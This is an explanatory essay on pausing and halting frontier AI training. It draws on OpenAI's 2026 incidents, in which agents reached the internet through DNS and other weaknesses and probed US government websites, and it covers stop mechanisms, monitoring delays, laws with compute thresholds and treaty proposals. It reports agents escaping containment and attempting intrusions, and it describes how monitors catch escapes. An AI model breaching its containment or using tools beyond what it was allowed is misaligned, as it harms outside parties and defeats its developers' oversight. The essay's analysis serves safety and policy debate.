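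The wider pause seems to have taken longer still to begin. 日本時事新聞 gives its dates as 20 September to 1 October, but OpenAI's incident report says the company stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates that decision to Friday 25 September. Some of the other runs may therefore have continued for several days after OpenAI learned that one of its safety assumptions was false.

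The company has since built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system connects to every research workload that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off output at the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The models also stop if the system breaks down. The delay arises because computers store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

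The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the run. Under the August deadlines, detection and checking could take an hour before that, so the switch would account for about 1% of the total delay. OpenAI's more important change was to have the system stop a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This removes the half-hour for human checking but not the time needed for detection. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, and in 15 minutes a group of that size does as much work as one agent running for more than 100 days.

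Keeping models offline gives monitors more time to catch an agent that is trying to escape, because it has to break through several barriers before it can harm anyone outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current approach, and 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection.

### What allows a run to resume

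After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. When the company announced this on 18 August, many Astra and cyber-related workloads were still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. Reviewing workloads separately is a good way to lift a halt, because work that meets the standard can restart without waiting for the rest, and nobody is under pressure to approve everything at once.

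OpenAI would end the September pause only after it had confirmed that the DNS weakness was closed and had run further attack tests. It also added blocks in two independent layers. Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the escape had happened and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour. Starting a new run was wise because, as with the research model behind the July breach, repairing the network could not undo what the model might have learned while containment was failing.

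The conditions were narrow, however. Agents had already reached the internet by different routes in May and July, so the DNS hole was at least the third weakness in about four months, and closing it did little to show that no others remained. The wider attack tests were meant to address this, but a company can always run more attacks or decide that it has run enough. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but a company's confidence is hard for outsiders to check. A stricter condition would have specified in advance the number and type of attacks the containment had to withstand, and what result would keep the run halted.

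### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of what people know about these stops comes from OpenAI, including the figures for the alert deadlines, the cost of monitoring and the 35-second stop, and the statement that frontier training is offline. These claims may well be accurate, since OpenAI also disclosed facts that reflected badly on it, including the two and a half hours.

There is better outside evidence about the incidents. Outsiders can sometimes see the harm a model does or attempts, but they can hardly ever see a test that ended safely or a run that stopped in time. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the Hugging Face breach, and the security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI during its inquiry. Condon reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US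 Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article appeared.

Tang (2026) explains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* why publishing a safety case does not solve this. Even if anyone can inspect a company's testing software, outsiders cannot confirm that the company tested the system people are using, or that its record of the test is complete. Tang contrasts this with software whose components each have a digital fingerprint, so that others can rebuild the program and check that it matches.

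Some of OpenAI's figures would be easy to verify. An auditor with authority to order an unannounced stop could time it to check the 35-second figure. Auditors could also plant harmless imitations of an escape and count how many the monitors detect, though the result would hold only for escapes that resembled the imitations.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not make the same pause

Anthropic said in August that its safety guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That would be a good reason not to pause if true, but in its October review METR attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards.

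Beijing Business Today reported that by late September Anthropic had paused non-essential training after all, frozen the configuration of some RL environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

In February 2026, Anthropic had already given another reason for not pausing. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy that month and dropped a commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help no one by stopping while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy relies more on regular public risk reports. Under it, Anthropic would delay development mainly if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

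The two reasons for not pausing lead to different decisions. If safeguards make a pause unnecessary, evidence that they are inadequate should lead to one. But if competition makes a pause pointless, no evidence about Anthropic's own models would justify pausing unless rivals also slowed down or Anthropic was ahead of them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety-case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level of capability. It extends those reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Reviewing internal use is better than waiting for release, but a model can escape during training, before anyone uses it. OpenAI's September guidelines deal with the training stage more directly.

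### Compute thresholds and the law

A gate can also depend on how much computing a training run uses. Developers plan that amount in advance, so a compute threshold, unlike a capability test, can apply before the model has learned anything. California, New York and the European Union all use compute to decide which models their laws cover.

| Law | Threshold (total training operations) | Main duties that can begin before release | Power over a training run |
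|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | Cannot order a stop |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Cannot order a stop |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold | Indirect, through power to restrict or withdraw a model from the market |

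The heaviest duties in California fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as TensorFeed notes. New York uses the same revenue figure.

Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, most of that year's models were below its threshold. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the law would not require the framework to cover the smaller models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so many of them may well have exceeded it. The Commission can also apply the EU's rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

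Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. These make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same level of ability, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. After three years it would fall below even the EU's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover more and more models already known to be harmless. It would be better to use planned compute as an early warning that a run needs attention, and capability tests during the run to decide whether it may continue.

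None of these laws creates the kind of training gate OpenAI describes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the California and EU laws, applies to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident in which an agent bypassed a DNS filter to question a chatbot would probably not qualify.

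The EU's rules reach furthest into development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, under which a company should continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Regulators can question the company's own judgement. But the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so a developer that trained a dangerous model and never sold it might avoid most of the law's duties.

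Some US legislators want stronger powers. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) says lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, which included a Meta model hacking an outside system during a badly configured test. Such a power would help only if officials learned of the danger in time, so incident reporting would have to be faster and broader than California now requires.

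### Halts that cover every developer

A gate at one company cannot stop another company from training a dangerous model. The widest public call for a general halt was an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The statement, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

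Those conditions make this a halt rather than a pause. The statement doesn't specify which body would decide whether scientists agree, or what evidence should persuade them. It also doesn't specify how to tell whether a particular training run will produce superintelligence, which governments would have to know before they could forbid the run.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities before they need it, because they could not improvise it in an emergency. Governments would have to know where advanced AI chips are, monitor how their owners use them, and be able to shut down prohibited work. They would also have to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading to places they could not monitor.

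The same institute later drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility.

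The chip limit and the training limit fit together. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The time a run needs on *n* such chips is therefore

time = total operations / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

At that speed, 16 unregistered chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which would be very hard to hide.

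Better algorithms weaken this plan as well. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen chips could perform that many in about three weeks. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This rule is much more intrusive than a limit on chips. It would also be harder for inspectors to enforce, because researchers can do some of this work with small experiments.

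OpenAI moved some way towards coordination late in the year. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, whether or not governments support them, and will promote compatible international methods for deciding when development "should slow or stop".

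This is a notable position for a company competing to develop AI. But supporting a method for making such decisions is a weaker commitment than agreeing to obey a particular decision, and a developer can leave a voluntary standard whenever it chooses. Governments have so far committed to less. Condon reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

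### Objections to stopping

The most common objection is that less careful rivals will overtake a developer that stops. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. Such a clause lets one careless competitor weaken the standards of all the others.

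The objection is sound only if continuing reduces the rival's risk by more than the developer's own run adds. Suppose that a careful developer's next run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's run has a 3% chance. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is 3%. If it continues and the rival's risk stays the same, the total is about 4%. To lower the total by continuing, it would have to cut the rival's risk to below about 2%. A leading developer might manage this by sharing safety methods, setting standards that others follow, or keeping rivals from getting so far ahead that they control the technology. Continuing could also increase the danger by pushing the rival to hurry. A developer who uses this argument should therefore explain how its next training run will make other people's runs safer.

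Competition is a much weaker reason to avoid short pauses. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of its research. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, and that the leading companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The obvious next step for developers who say they would slow down if others did is to agree on which test results would make them all pause.

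Another objection is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Many of the failures described earlier appeared only in capable models, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. A ban on all use of frontier models would hurt this research. The September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so it must have delayed some safety tests. But researchers can keep studying existing models while developers refrain from training stronger ones, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest run and gathered evidence from smaller ones. The objection is strongest for a long halt. After a few years, researchers might have learned most of what they could from existing models, and the failures they most wanted to understand might occur only in models that nobody was allowed to build.

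It is also hard to verify that everyone has stopped. Inspectors could probably find a run on tens of thousands of chips, but they might miss work on algorithms or a small run that relied on recent improvements. Even within a company, a stop has to cover training, testing and staff use, since the July breach began in a test. An agreement could still be useful if cheating was possible, because a secret programme that had to stay small would usually progress more slowly than an open one, and the other parties would have longer to notice it. Whether that is enough depends on how close the best existing models are to the danger.

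A halt may also be hard to lift. OpenAI could end its September pause after 11 days because it had identified a fault that engineers could repair. Nobody can identify a comparable repair that would make superintelligence safe, and waiting for scientists to agree could mean waiting forever if only testing the finished system could convince them. A halt that nobody expects to end also encourages cheating. Governments could reduce these problems by funding the missing safety research and requiring an independent body to review the conditions for lifting the halt at fixed dates. That body should be able to change a condition that no longer makes sense, but training should not restart just because a review date has passed.
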